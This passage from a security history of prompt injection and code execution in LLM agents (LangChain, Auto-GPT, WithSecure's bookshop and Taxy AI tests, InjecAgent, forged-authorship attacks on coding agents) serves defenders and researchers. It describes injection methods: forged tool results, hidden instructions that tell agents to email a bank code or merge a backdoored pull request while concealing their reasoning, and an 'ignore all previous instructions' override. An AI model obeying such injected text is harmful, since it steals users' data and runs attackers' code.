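NVIDIA's team typed its attacks directly into the chains. It tested all three chains with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that had often failed to keep following injected instructions in Greshake and colleagues' tests. That weakness hardly mattered here because the attacker needed only one response. The team expected other models to require slight changes to the wording of the attacks.

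With direct input, the attacker is the application's own user. Attackers gain nothing by running the attack on their own laptop, where they can already run any program. The attack becomes serious when a company offers the chain through a public website, because any visitor can then run programs on the company's server. In the attack on Auto-GPT, by contrast, the user was the victim and a stranger had written the page.

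An attacker's text could have reached the arithmetic chain if a developer pasted fetched material into the question, for instance so users could ask for the total of an emailed invoice. It could also have arrived through an agent with both a search tool and the calculator, which LangChain's ReAct agents could have. The agent would read a page with instructions to send a "calculation" to the calculator. If the agent passed the text on unchanged, the chain would put it into a second prompt, and the model would return the attacker's code for the chain to run.

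The attacker would then have had to succeed with two requests to a model, as Positive Security did when it got its text through Auto-GPT's summary. NVIDIA noted that outside material could influence a chain this way but did not demonstrate it. The 2023 examples therefore prove what the chains did with a model's output, but not how often a web page could have controlled that output.

### Treating the model's output as the attacker's

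NVIDIA's main recommendation for both routes is that developers treat all model output as potentially malicious and as controlled by anyone who could add text to the prompt. They should check the output before using it, restrict calls to outside services to a fixed form, and give each component only the access it needs.

NVIDIA also proposed a stricter rule that each call to a service should have the lowest level of privilege held by anyone who contributed to the prompt. Under this rule, Auto-GPT would have lost permission to run code as soon as it read a stranger's page, because a stranger had no right to run programs on the user's computer. This would have stopped Positive Security's attack. It would also have blocked legitimate tasks, such as following an online installation guide, unless the user approved the steps separately.

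The rule also requires the program to record where each part of the context came from. This would have been difficult in the original Auto-GPT, whose saved files could contain text from the web. NVIDIA acknowledged that this was complex and advised that, in general, a tool that needs authorisation should not run after any other tool has run. That is simple to enforce, but it rules out much of what people wanted agents to do.

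### A search through eleven frameworks

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) looked for the same fault in other software. (RCE is remote code execution, the ability to run code on someone else's machine.) They built a tool, LLMSmith, and applied it to 11 frameworks, including LangChain, Auto-GPT and LlamaIndex, a LangChain competitor.

LLMSmith starts from functions that can run code, such as `exec` and `eval`, and works backwards. It finds the files that mention the function, identifies what calls it, and then follows the chain of callers until it reaches a function that application developers would use directly. The result is a path from a user's request to code execution. LLMSmith does not check whether an attacker's text can travel the whole path, so the researchers did that by hand.

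With this shortcut, LLMSmith found 51 paths in under a minute. An existing analysis tool found 13 and could not finish analyzing LangChain or LlamaIndex in a day. The researchers could use 44 of LLMSmith's paths to run arbitrary code. They give the false-positive rate as 13.7% in one place and 2.0% in another. The first figure matches the seven paths they could not exploit, and the second would match a single path that LLMSmith had traced wrongly.

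The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 CVEs resulted. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 through a prompt, while the other three needed a malicious file or a direct request to the program. The study's first preprint reported 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, and at least one later survey repeats those lower figures.

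Auto-GPT was the only framework in which the researchers found no vulnerability of their own. They credited this to Auto-GPT running each script the model wrote in a separate container. However, at least in the versions that Positive Security attacked, Auto-GPT did this only when it ran directly on the host. The study also tested only whether code could reach the host, so it would not have counted a script that used the container's network connection to do harm elsewhere.

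PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about tables, was harder to attack than LangChain. Its developers had written a sandbox that blocked certain words and functions. It also surrounded each question with a long prompt, which gave some protection by accident, as Auto-GPT's summary did, because a short injected instruction often had little effect inside it. The researchers got past both defenses by using common jailbreaking phrases to make the model follow their instructions, then having it write code that reached the forbidden functions through Python's less familiar features.

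### Attacks on working applications

The team then tested 51 public web applications. They found 24 of them, all with available source code, by searching GitHub for code that used vulnerable functions. They chose the other 27 from app directories and social networks because the descriptions suggested a similar design.

They first checked whether an application was really running code, because a model can invent plausible output. They asked for results that a model can hardly guess, such as the hash of a random string (a long value calculated from the text). If the application passed, they tried a harmless system command, then a connection to an outside server, and finally a program that would give them lasting control.

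| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Tested | 51 |
| Passed the check for real code execution | 20 |
| Ran the researchers' system commands | 16 |
| Gave them control of the server | 14 |
| Gave them full administrative rights | 4 |

Another application was vulnerable to SQL injection, bringing the number of successful attacks to 17. Seven of the 16 applications that ran commands did so after a plain request. Another seven required some persuasion of the model, and two required code that evaded restrictions on Python.

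Liu and colleagues picked applications that looked vulnerable, so the one-third success rate does not apply to applications in general. But many of the attacks failed for reasons other than good security. Thirteen applications were malfunctioning and ten could not run code at all. The attacks succeeded against 17 of the remaining 28. The researchers attributed only two failures to protective measures around code execution, and both applications ran the code in the visitor's own browser. This protects the server completely, but it slows the first visit and limits which libraries the code can use.

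Attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with public code and on only three of the others. Access to the code surely helps an attacker, as the researchers suggested. However, nine of the applications without public code could not run code at all, compared with one of those with public code, so much of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the applications.

The researchers also used local copies of real applications to show how an attack could spread to other users. Once they controlled the server, they changed the application to record the OpenAI keys visitors entered, while it otherwise worked normally. Visitors would not have seen a dangerous command they could refuse, because the change happened on the server.

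### What later reviews still found

Code execution through a model's output makes up a small share of the known flaws in this kind of software. In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) classified 529 vulnerabilities reported in 75 language-model projects between January 2023 and October 2024. They put 28 of them, about 5%, in the category for failing to check model output. Path traversal, the fault in Auto-GPT's file names, accounted for 130.

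The 5% may be too low, because an analyst can file the same flaw under code injection, a separate category with 29 entries. The totals also depend on where people looked, and about two-thirds of the reports the team examined closely came from one website that pays for discoveries. These reports are a better guide to which mistakes developers make than to how often attackers exploit them.

One of the team's examples is a LangChain chain that wrote queries for Neo4j, a graph database, and ran them without checking them. Its CVE dates from 2024, a year after NVIDIA described the same design in the SQL chain. Wang and colleagues also found that 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities had fixes. About 8% of the fixes were ineffective, and 34 vulnerabilities recurred as a result.

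In October 2025, NVIDIA's red team published its most significant findings from several years of testing AI applications before release. One of the most serious and frequent problems was still running model-written code without enough isolation. Developers often started running such code to draw charts, then extended its use to calculations or data analysis. The team warned that an attacker could exploit this weakness through direct or indirect prompt injection. It recommended that programs parse the model's answer only to determine what the user wants, then choose from a fixed set of permitted functions. It advised that applications that need to run new code do so in an isolated sandbox.

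NVIDIA's later post *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* again lists tools that allow arbitrary code execution, as one of four recurring failures from six months of testing agents. Another is a lack of limits on outgoing network connections, which Positive Security's attack also relied on.

### A flaw in the core

LangChain's core was still vulnerable after the project moved the risky chains out of the main package. In December 2025, the security startup Cyata announced a critical flaw in the core, CVE-2025-68664, in *All I Want for Christmas is Your Secrets*. Cyata researcher Yarden Porat had reported it to LangChain on 4 December, according to *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure* (Paganini, 2025).

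LangChain's core library can convert its objects to plain data for storage and later rebuild them. It marks these objects with a special key so that it can recognise them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) explains that two functions failed to neutralise this key when it appeared in ordinary data. If an attacker put the key in data they controlled, LangChain would later mistake that data for one of its own objects and rebuild it. The record lists a severity of 9.3. SiliconANGLE's *Critical ‘LangGrinch’ vulnerability in langchain-core puts AI agent secrets at risk* (2025) reports that an attacker could steal passwords and other secrets, and might be able to run code under certain conditions.

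An injected instruction could cause a model's answer to include such data. An application that saved the answer and reloaded it could be at risk even if it had no calculator, database or Python tool. This fault differs from that of the 2023 chains, which ran the model's code on purpose.

It was also easier to repair, because stored data never needs to be treated as a LangChain object, whereas the spreadsheet agents have to run code that nobody has seen before. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 correct the two functions so that the core can distinguish its own key from the same key in someone's text, even if an attacker dictated the text.

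## Forged tool results in ReAct agents

In November 2023, the security company WithSecure published *Synthetic Recollections*, a test of an assistant that could only look things up and issue refunds. Unlike LangChain's risky chains, it could not run code. A customer got a refund they weren't entitled to by typing text that looked like the result of a tool the assistant had already used.

### The ReAct loop

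ReAct, short for "reason and act", is a method that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. An agent of this kind consists of a language model, some tools, and an executor, which is an ordinary program that connects the two. It works through a task in a cycle:

1. The model writes a thought about what to do next, followed by an action that names a tool and its input.
2. The executor finds the action in the model's answer and runs the tool.
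3. The executor adds the tool's output to the context, labelled as an observation.
4. The model receives the longer context and writes its next thought and action.

The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer. Writing out thoughts tends to improve the model's reasoning and lets a user see roughly what the agent is doing.

The context is also the model's only record of its own work. To tell whether it has already checked something, the model can only look for an action and an observation in the text. The executor has better information because it ran the tools, but nothing in WithSecure's assistant compared the text with what the executor had done.

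### The bookshop assistant

WithSecure used GPT-4 and LangChain to build a chat assistant for a fictional bookshop. The assistant had four tools, for listing a customer's orders, fetching the refund policy, getting the current date and issuing refunds. The policy allowed refunds only for unshipped orders placed more than two weeks earlier.

The developer instructed the assistant to serve only the logged-in customer, take the date from the tool and never from the customer, and check the date, policy and order before paying anything.

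These rules worked when a customer made an ordinary request. On 4 October, the customer asked for a refund on *The Great Gatsby*, a $6.99 order from 27 September that the shop had not shipped. The assistant used three of its tools and refused because only a week had passed. When the customer gave a different date, the assistant refused to accept it.

The customer then repeated the request and added a few lines, in the format of the assistant's own record, showing a call to the date tool and a result of 30 November. GPT-4 relied on the forged result instead of calling the real date tool, so the order appeared old enough for a refund.

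For the second forgery, WithSecure chose a $7.99 copy of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which was ineligible for a refund whatever the order date because the shop had already delivered it. This time the added lines imitated the list of orders. They listed the book as not shipped, moved the order date back to August and raised the price to $7000.99. GPT-4 issued a refund of $7000.99 without looking up the real orders.

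### Why a forged result worked better than a request

When a customer asked for a refund outside the policy, GPT-4 usually refused, because OpenAI had trained it to follow the developer's instructions and the request conflicted with them. The forged tool result didn't conflict with any instruction. The instructions required the assistant to get the date from its tool, and the context appeared to show that it had. Given the forged date, the policy allowed the refund.

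WithSecure therefore did not need a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules. Training the model to obey the developer more faithfully might not have helped much, because an obedient model could still apply the right rules to false information. The model needed a reliable way to tell a tool's output from a customer's message, but this assistant relied on labels and formatting that anyone could type.

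WithSecure also tried a more direct attack, which made the model issue a command of the attacker's choice. The customer asked GPT-4 to repeat text that contained a complete refund command for $10000.99. When GPT-4 repeated it, the command became part of the model's answer, so the executor ran it like any other action. NVIDIA had used the same trick to get code through LangChain's arithmetic chain.

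The two attacks target different parts of the agent. The executor never runs the tool call in a forged record, but the model reads the false result and chooses a real action based on it. In the direct attack, the executor runs exactly what the attacker wrote, regardless of the facts of the order.

The direct attack is more precise, but the model has to write out the forbidden command and may recognise it. GPT-4 refused to repeat a command that would have listed another customer's orders, but complied after WithSecure disguised the customer's number as an order number. WithSecure published one example of each attack and no success rates, so the tests show that both could work but not how often they did.

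In all these tests, the attacker was a customer who typed the forged text into the shop's chat, and the victim was the shop. WithSecure suggested that forged text could also arrive indirectly, in a book review that the assistant fetched for someone else, but did not test this.

An attacker who wrote such a review would have needed a goal other than a refund, because the refund would go to whichever customer was chatting, and the attacker would not know what that customer had ordered. But there was already some evidence that fetched text could carry a forged record. In June, Positive Security had used a page that imitated a series of requests and answers to get instructions past Auto-GPT's summary.

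### Tools that check their own inputs

WithSecure assumed that attackers would eventually succeed in injecting text, so it mainly recommended securing the tools. The tool that lists orders should take the customer's identity from the website's login session rather than from the model, or at least reject any customer number from the model that doesn't match the session. The refund tool should itself check that the order qualifies and the amount is right.

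These checks would have stopped all the attacks on the bookshop. The refund tool would have read the real date instead of the forged one and found that a week was too short for a refund. It would also have seen in the shop's database that *To Kill a Mockingbird* had cost $7.99 and had already arrived. The command for $10000.99 would have failed for the same reasons, and a request for another customer's orders would have returned the attacker's own. Even if the model had accepted every forgery, the shop would have lost nothing, although the model might still have told the customer that a refund was on its way.

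This remedy suits a refund tool because the shop has a written policy and its records contain every fact the policy depends on. The tool can determine whether a refund is due without reading the conversation. A customer's claim that a book arrived damaged would be harder to verify, because the database would have no record of the damage.

This kind of check works far less well for a command that can run any code. Auto-GPT's `execute_python_code` could have checked the file name, and a later version did, but the command had no database in which to look up whether the user wanted a particular script. A script that downloads and starts another program might be an attack or the first step of an installation the user had asked for. The two differ only in what the user intended, which the command would have to infer from the same context the attacker had written in.

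WithSecure, like NVIDIA, advised developers to limit the freedom that tools give an agent. For example, a tool that only draws charts could check the table and chart type it receives. But Auto-GPT's users wanted an agent that could attempt tasks its developers had not foreseen.

Many tools fall in between. An email tool can check whether a recipient is in the user's address book, but not whether the user wanted to send that person a particular document.

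### A browser agent with two actions

WithSecure's follow-up study did test fetched text. WithSecure attacked Taxy AI, an open-source browser extension released as a research preview, to avoid exposing weaknesses in a commercial product. Taxy AI ran a version of the ReAct loop. It gave the model a simplified copy of the current page with each button and text field numbered, and the model could click on one of these or type into it.

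Taxy AI had only two actions, but it could use them in a browser already logged in to the user's accounts. In the first demonstration, the user asked it to read new email. One message contained a new task, and the agent carried it out, searching the mailbox for a secret bank code and emailing it to the attacker.

When the agent left a page, it forgot the contents and kept only its own thoughts and actions. The hostile email therefore included an instruction to repeat the new task in full in every thought, so the agent still had the instructions after it closed the email.

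In the second demonstration, the user asked the agent to review the open issues in a GitHub project. An issue written by the attacker directed the agent to a pull request (a proposed code change) that contained a backdoor. The pull request's description held further instructions in characters invisible to people but readable by the model, and the agent merged the change.

The hidden text claimed that the agent had already reviewed the code and found it safe, and it ended with a sentence formatted as one of the agent's own thoughts. This combined ordinary injected instructions with a small forgery of the agent's history. WithSecure did not test the two separately, so it is unclear whether the forgery made any difference.

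A user watching the screen could have seen both attacks happen. The pull request contained an instruction to write only a single uninformative word as the agent's thought, which would have hidden its reasons. But an agent with no other memory can then lose track of what it has done, which WithSecure found was a problem in attacks with several steps. Attacks would be easier to conceal if the agent had a second, hidden memory.

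Taxy AI had no approval step, and WithSecure recommended adding one before every action. It also recommended blocking invisible characters and scanning for known injections, but acknowledged that attackers could evade such detectors. Tools that check their own inputs would have helped little here, because a click on "merge" is identical whether the user or an attacker wanted it.

### The first large measurement

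The WithSecure studies gave examples but no rates. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *INJECAGENT*, provided one of the first measurements across many tools and models. They wrote 17 user requests, each of which made an agent fetch something a stranger could have edited, such as a product review or a shared note. They combined each request with 62 attacker instructions, making 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions would harm the user directly, such as by unlocking a front door, and 32 would steal private data and email it to the attacker.

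The benchmark starts after the agent has fetched the hostile text and tests what it does next. GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt carried out the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases, even though the prompt included an instruction not to use tools in harmful ways. When Zhan and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions, the rate rose to 47%.

The same sentence had the opposite effect on Anthropic's Claude 2, whose rate fell from 11% to 3%. It was a blatant attempt to override instructions, which may have made the attack easier for that model to detect. Meta's open model Llama 2 70B followed the attacker in more than 80% of cases with or without the extra sentence.

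In the data-theft cases without the extra sentence, GPT-4 collected the private data 33% of the time, and in 98% of those cases it then emailed the data to the attacker. The need for a second action seems to have done little to prevent the theft.

A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to call tools did much better, at about 7% with either wording. It did not use the ReAct text format, so the improvement could have come from the training, the format or both. The rates exclude answers that Zhan and colleagues could not interpret as a valid next step. All the models are old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

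### Where in a task the injection appears

InjecAgent puts the hostile text in the first tool result, so it does not test what happens when the text appears later. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) varied the position. The study used 20 tasks with simulated tools and ran 460 trials for about 36 cents. It counted an attack as successful if the attacker's address, file or other target appeared in the input to a tool that could act on it.

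With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, Rashidi ran each task once for every position:

| Tool result with the injection | Trials | Agent got that far | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 12 (60%) |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 (20%) |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 (10%) |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the decline came from the agent finishing early rather than growing resistance. When Rashidi moved the injection from the first result to the second, the agent reached it in only seven trials, because it could often answer the user after one lookup. The zeros in the last two rows partly result from the design. No task needed more than three tools, so the agent saw a fourth or fifth result only if it made an unnecessary call.

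Among the trials in which the agent reached the text, the share of successful attacks also fell, from 12 of 18 to 4 of 7 and then 2 of 7. Rashidi suggested that earlier, harmless results might make a late injection seem out of place. With only seven trials in each of the last two groups, the fall could easily be chance. The tasks that reached a third tool also differed from those that ended after one. A programming fault kept the injected text from reaching the agent in five combinations of task and position, and the table counts these among the trials in which the agent did not get far enough to see the text.

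Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, followed no injections at any position. But in nine of the 20 trials with the injection in the first tool result, it called no tool and so never saw the injection. It sometimes answered as if it already had the user's calendar.

Rashidi warned that Haiku's rate might rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use its tools. The data don't support so large a rise, since Haiku resisted in all 11 trials in which it called a tool. But 11 trials are too few to establish complete resistance, and the result is still compatible with a true rate of a quarter.

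The wording mattered for GPT-4o-mini. A plain request in the first result succeeded in 25% of trials, a claim of authority in 60%, and a message that put the agent in a new "mode" in 75%. Rashidi compared the other wordings only with the claim of authority and found no statistically significant difference. A direct comparison of the 25% and 75% rates would probably show one under the same test. The success rate was almost the same whether the agent was allowed three, five or seven turns.

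Rashidi recommended cleaning at least the first tool result, since two-thirds of the successful attacks occurred there. That share is partly due to the tasks being short, and an attacker who knew that only the first result was cleaned could put the injected text in the second. The recommendation would have worked especially poorly for Auto-GPT, which could read dozens of pages in a session.

### Success rates in 2026

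Recent success rates against leading models vary widely with the kind of agent and its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Browser agents did worse. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Without extra safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on sale. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%.

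In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Both companies have since released newer models.

These numbers can't be used to rank the companies, because each company chose its own attacks and settings. VentureBeat pointed out, for example, that the earlier document for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors to other services. Rates without extra safeguards vary widely even within one company, from the 0.09% that Trajectory Labs measured on Anthropic's coding agent to the 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 in a browser. All of these rates are below the 90% that Positive Security reported for its tailored attack on Auto-GPT.

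### Forged authorship in current agents

Most of these tests measure whether a model obeys a stranger's instructions. Forged facts are a separate problem that current agents handle much less well. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied text that imitates the information an agent uses to decide what to trust, such as the name of a comment's author or the record of an earlier tool call.

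In one demonstration, a user asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended on GitHub. This was a sensible precaution, because anyone can comment there. The attacker posted one comment that looked to the model like two, the second by the maintainer. GitHub had recorded the real author, but the agent still ran the attacker's command. The attack worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

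In another demonstration, which closely resembled the bookshop one, a user asked the agents to review a pull request and merge it if the code was safe. The pull request's description contained forged output from a code review tool, showing harmless code. The agents reviewed that code and merged the real, malicious change without seeing it. The forgery reached them through text they had fetched, a route that WithSecure had only proposed.

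All three agents asked for approval by default, but the explanation they showed the user repeated the forged claim that the maintainer recommended the command or that the review had found nothing wrong. Even a user who read approval requests carefully could have been misled unless they checked GitHub.

Choi and colleagues tested injected instructions and forged data against an agent that used GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking and similar services. The instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 cases, and the forged data in 49.1% of 108. This gap may be partly due to novelty, because the instructions came from an existing public benchmark that developers have had time to train against, while the researchers wrote the forgeries for their study. Even so, a detector built to find injected instructions flagged about a third of the instructions and none of the forgeries.

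One defence, marking the data with random labels that an attacker could not predict, reduced the attack's success rate to 28.7% and hardly affected ordinary tasks. Another, a strict system that tracked where each piece of data came from, stopped every forgery but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports.

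WithSecure's remedy would solve part of this problem. A merge tool could run only after checking in the executor's own log that the agent had fetched the real code, much as a refund tool checks the shop's records. A tool that runs commands has no comparable record to check, because GitHub can confirm who wrote a comment, but nothing in the command shows which comment it came from.

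## AutoGPT's repairs and later vulnerabilities

Auto-GPT's developers secured some of their tools in June 2023, five months before WithSecure recommended doing so. Within two weeks of Positive Security's first report, they had protected the container's settings, checked file names and filtered the console output. They did not fix the prompt injection that started the attack.

### Two weeks in June

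Positive Security sent its first report through a contact form and to the founder's email address, which suggests that the project had no private channel for security reports. The main dates, mostly from Positive Security's timeline, were these:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Positive Security reports the code execution, the Docker escape and the forged console messages. The Auto-GPT team confirms receipt. |
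| 19 June | The project releases versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2, which introduce the file-name flaw. |
| 20 June | Positive Security reports the file-name flaw and a weakness in the shell filter. The project opens a security channel on Discord, a chat service. |
| 21 June | The developers merge the repair for file names. |
| 26 June | They merge the repair for the settings file. |
| 27 June | They merge the repair for console messages. |
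| 28 June | The project releases version 0.4.3. |
| 29 June | Positive Security publishes its account. |
| 10 July | The project publishes its security advisories. |
| 13 July | The CVE records appear. |

The people preparing the 19 June release may not have known about the first report, sent five days earlier, because Positive Security could not discuss it with the maintainers until the Discord channel existed. After that, the developers merged all three fixes within a week. LangChain's developers had taken about six months to deal with the reports they received.

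The project was slower to tell its users about the repairs. Auto-GPT's release notes, *v0.4.3 alpha*, call the version a "maintenance release" and mention no security changes in their highlights. The full list of changes includes "Fix up Python execution commands", which was the file-name repair, and an entry about protecting two Docker files. It omits the repair for console messages, perhaps because the developers had not yet added it to the alpha version.

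Developers often stay quiet about a flaw until a repair is available, to avoid helping attackers. That reason no longer applied once Positive Security published a working script for the Docker escape on 29 June. Anyone who relied on the CVE catalogue for warnings learned of the flaw two weeks later.

### What each repair left

According to Auto-GPT's advisory, the repair for the Docker escape gave the container read-only access to the settings file and the `Dockerfile`, which contains the instructions for building the container. The rest of the project folder stayed writable, including Auto-GPT's own code and a file of settings that could switch on further commands. A hostile script could presumably still have changed what the agent did in its next session. Such changes would normally have taken effect only inside the container, but if the user sometimes ran the same copy directly on the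 host, the altered code would have run there.

To address the file-name flaw, the developers made Auto-GPT check where a file name led and reject locations outside the workspace. Kim and colleagues note that this works only if the user has configured the workspace folder properly. The command still ran whatever script the model supplied, as long as the file name passed the check. GitHub's copy of the advisory suggested that people who could not upgrade run Auto-GPT in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose loss would not matter.

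The third repair removed control characters from the model's output before Auto-GPT printed it. The filter matched known patterns, and Kim and colleagues warn that unusual codes could get past it. A stricter filter could have removed every control character except line breaks and tabs, since describing a plan doesn't require the others.

Positive Security listed the injection as affecting all versions if the user had authorised the commands. The developers did not fix it, and it received no CVE number, unlike the three flaws they did fix. A user who checked version 0.4.3 against a vulnerability database in July 2023 would have found the known flaws fixed, although a page could still make the agent run an attacker's code.

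### A filter that checked one word

Auto-GPT had optional commands that passed text from the model to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. Users who enabled these commands could list the programs the model was allowed to run, or those it was forbidden to run.

In the version that researchers later reported, AutoGPT compared only the first word of each line with its list of permitted programs. This is enough when a line contains one program with plain arguments. But a shell also accepts several commands on one line, separated by special characters, and it can run one command inside another and use the result. A line can therefore begin with a permitted program and run a forbidden one later. Some permitted programs can also start others. Allowing Python, for example, allows nearly anything a Python script can do.

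Positive Security reported on 20 June 2023 that an attacker could bypass the filter by adding a second command. The researchers saw no easy fix, because the model could not make full use of the shell without its more complex features, and checking every combination was not feasible. They thought the filter might make the agent less likely to use certain commands but could not stop an attacker.

A closely related weakness was published almost a year later as CVE-2024-1881. NVD's *CVE-2024-1881 Detail* rates it 9.8 out of 10, while huntr, a site that collects reports of software flaws, rated it 8.8. Both ratings are for an attack over a network that requires no action by a user. They seem too high for an agent on someone's laptop, where the user has to enable the shell commands and give the agent a task. NVD lists version 0.5.0 as affected and 0.5.1 as fixed, although its description gives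 the second number as "5.1.0", probably by mistake.

Kim and colleagues disagree with NVD about the repair. According to their survey, current versions still check only the first word and let combined commands through. NVD links to a patch but does not describe it.

The two accounts could be partly compatible. A program can start another program directly, without passing the command line to a shell. The special characters are then ordinary text, and the first word determines which program starts. A version of AutoGPT that ran commands this way would still check only one word, but an attacker could no longer run a second command by adding it to the line.

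Version 0.5.1 had a different problem with its list of forbidden programs. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-6091* (2024) explains that even if a user forbade a program by both its name and its location on the disk, an attacker could still run it by writing the location in an equivalent form. A list of permitted programs is safer in this respect because it excludes any spelling the user has not entered. Another agent, ZeptoClaw, also used the first-word check, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-5wp8-q9mx-8jx8*.

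### A website that gave orders directly

By version 0.5.0, AutoGPT could run as a server that received instructions from other software. OSV's *CVE-2024-1879* (2024) describes how a malicious website could send instructions to this server if the user visited the site in an ordinary browser while AutoGPT was running. The browser sent the site's request to AutoGPT, which did not check whether the user had intended it. By default, the site could also read AutoGPT's replies.

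This is cross-site request forgery, a web flaw much older than language models. Like the 2023 attack, it starts with a malicious page, but the agent never reads the page. The attacker does not have to mislead the model, because the instruction arrives through the channel meant for the user.

A web server can reliably block requests from other sites' pages by giving its own pages a secret value and rejecting requests that lack it. Kim and colleagues report that later versions of AutoGPT added such values and accepted requests only from pages on the same computer. Malicious browser extensions and other local programs could still get past these checks, but software already on the computer can often do harm without going through AutoGPT.

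### Whether the project could have repaired the cause

Kim and colleagues used CVE-2024-1881, CVE-2024-1879 and the three flaws from 2023 as a case study. They found that every patch addressed the consequences of an attack but not its cause. They recommended that AutoGPT scan web pages for injected instructions and track untrusted text to keep it from influencing commands such as `execute_python_code`.

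The finding is accurate for the settings file, the file name and the shell filter, where an injected instruction could still reach the model after the repair. It does not fit CVE-2024-1879, because that attack involved no prompt injection, and the survey's own table does not list it as a prompt injection attack. A missing check on requests caused that vulnerability, and the patch added one.

In June 2023, the developers had few ways to fix the cause of the other flaws. They used OpenAI's models, so they could not train GPT-4 to ignore instructions in a web page. Kim and colleagues cite two methods for such training, StruQ and SecAlign, both from papers published in 2025. The developers could add a filter, but an attacker could work around it. Positive Security considered Willison's proposal to split the work between two models and concluded that Auto-GPT could not use it, because the project's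 central idea was that each command's output should influence the next action.

As a crude way of tracking untrusted text, the developers could have made Auto-GPT cancel any advance approvals whenever it opened a web page and ask the user again before running code. This would have interrupted the attack in Positive Security's video and given the user a chance to refuse the script. The developers could also have run the model's scripts in a separate container without the user's keys, even on Docker installations. These changes would have made the attack harder or less damaging, but a page could still have changed which commands the model issued.

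The survey is therefore right about what the patches left undone, but this is weak evidence that the developers overlooked an available solution. Kim and colleagues also examined six other open-source agents in versions from 2025, two years after Auto-GPT's repairs. These included Codex and Gemini CLI, which come from companies with far greater resources. None of the six tracked how untrusted text affected the agent's actions, and none of the three coding agents scanned incoming text for injections. The survey concludes that practical, general-purpose defences "remain largely elusive".

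### From a program to a platform

AutoGPT 0.5.1 came out in 2024, and its release notes on GitHub list several security changes. This version disabled the commands for running code when Docker was unavailable, and it showed at startup whether code execution was on. The project also adopted a security policy, a document that normally explains how to report a flaw.

The same release gave the command for reading web pages an option to return the raw content, which was useful for tasks that needed exact wording. The option would also have helped an attacker, because the page summary had been the main obstacle to Positive Security's attack in 2023. With raw content, an attacker's instructions could presumably reach the model intact, without the special link or the second injection.

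The company has since built a different product, the AutoGPT Platform. Users create agents by connecting ready-made blocks in a graph, where each block performs a task such as searching the web. The platform runs on a server and has user accounts. AutoGPT's documentation now lists the original program under "classic".

A graph probably gives a hostile page less influence than Auto-GPT's loop did. If the user decides how the blocks connect, the page can corrupt the data passed between them but cannot easily add a step that runs code. However, a block that lets a model choose among many tools would restore much of the page's influence.

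OSV's *CVE-2024-10457* (2025) describes the later flaw closest to the 2023 attack. In a beta version of the platform, the web search and GitHub blocks could send requests to places the user had not intended if an untrusted source controlled their inputs. An attacker might have used this to obtain passwords or explore a private network. In a graph that feeds text from one block into another, the untrusted source could be a web page, although the entry does not describe such an attack.

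The platform tried to block requests to private networks, but researchers found ways around this protection. CVELogic lists a DNS rebinding flaw from April 2025, in which a web address leads somewhere harmless when a program checks it and somewhere else when the program uses it. OSV's *CVE-2026-56663* describes another bypass, which involved writing an internal address in a newer format that the filter did not recognise. The shell filter had failed in a similar way, because it treated text differently from the software that later acted on it.

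The most serious of these flaws involved a development tool that could write Python code to the server and run it. The developers had marked this block as disabled, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-24780* (2026) reports that any logged-in user could still run it. On a default self-hosted installation, an attacker could register an account to gain that access. OSV's *CVE-2026-26020* describes a second route, in which the user placed the disabled block inside a graph. The developers closed that route in version 0.6.48. Auto-GPT's file-name flaw also came from a check that was applied inconsistently, since a newer command lacked the workspace check that another command used.

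CVELogic also lists CVE-2025-1040, a flaw in how the platform's output block handled text templates, which could let a user run code on the server. It affected "AutoGPT versions 0.3.4 and earlier", which probably refers to the platform, because the 2023 program had no such block. The platform evidently restarted the version numbers, so readers could easily mistake the flaw for one in the original Auto-GPT. By mid-2026, vuln.today was listing ordinary web faults, such as a signup link that could run an attacker's script in the victim's browser.

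None of these CVE entries describes a web page that misled a model. But the prompt injection against Auto-GPT had no CVE, so the CVE catalogue is poor evidence of whether the platform's agents resist prompt injection.

### Whether anyone exploited the 2023 flaws

No one appears to have reported an attack on real Auto-GPT users that exploited the 2023 flaws. When CISA assessed the settings-file and file-name flaws in October 2024, it recorded no exploitation of either. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-1881* (2024), CISA knew of a proof of concept for the shell-filter flaw but not of active exploitation.

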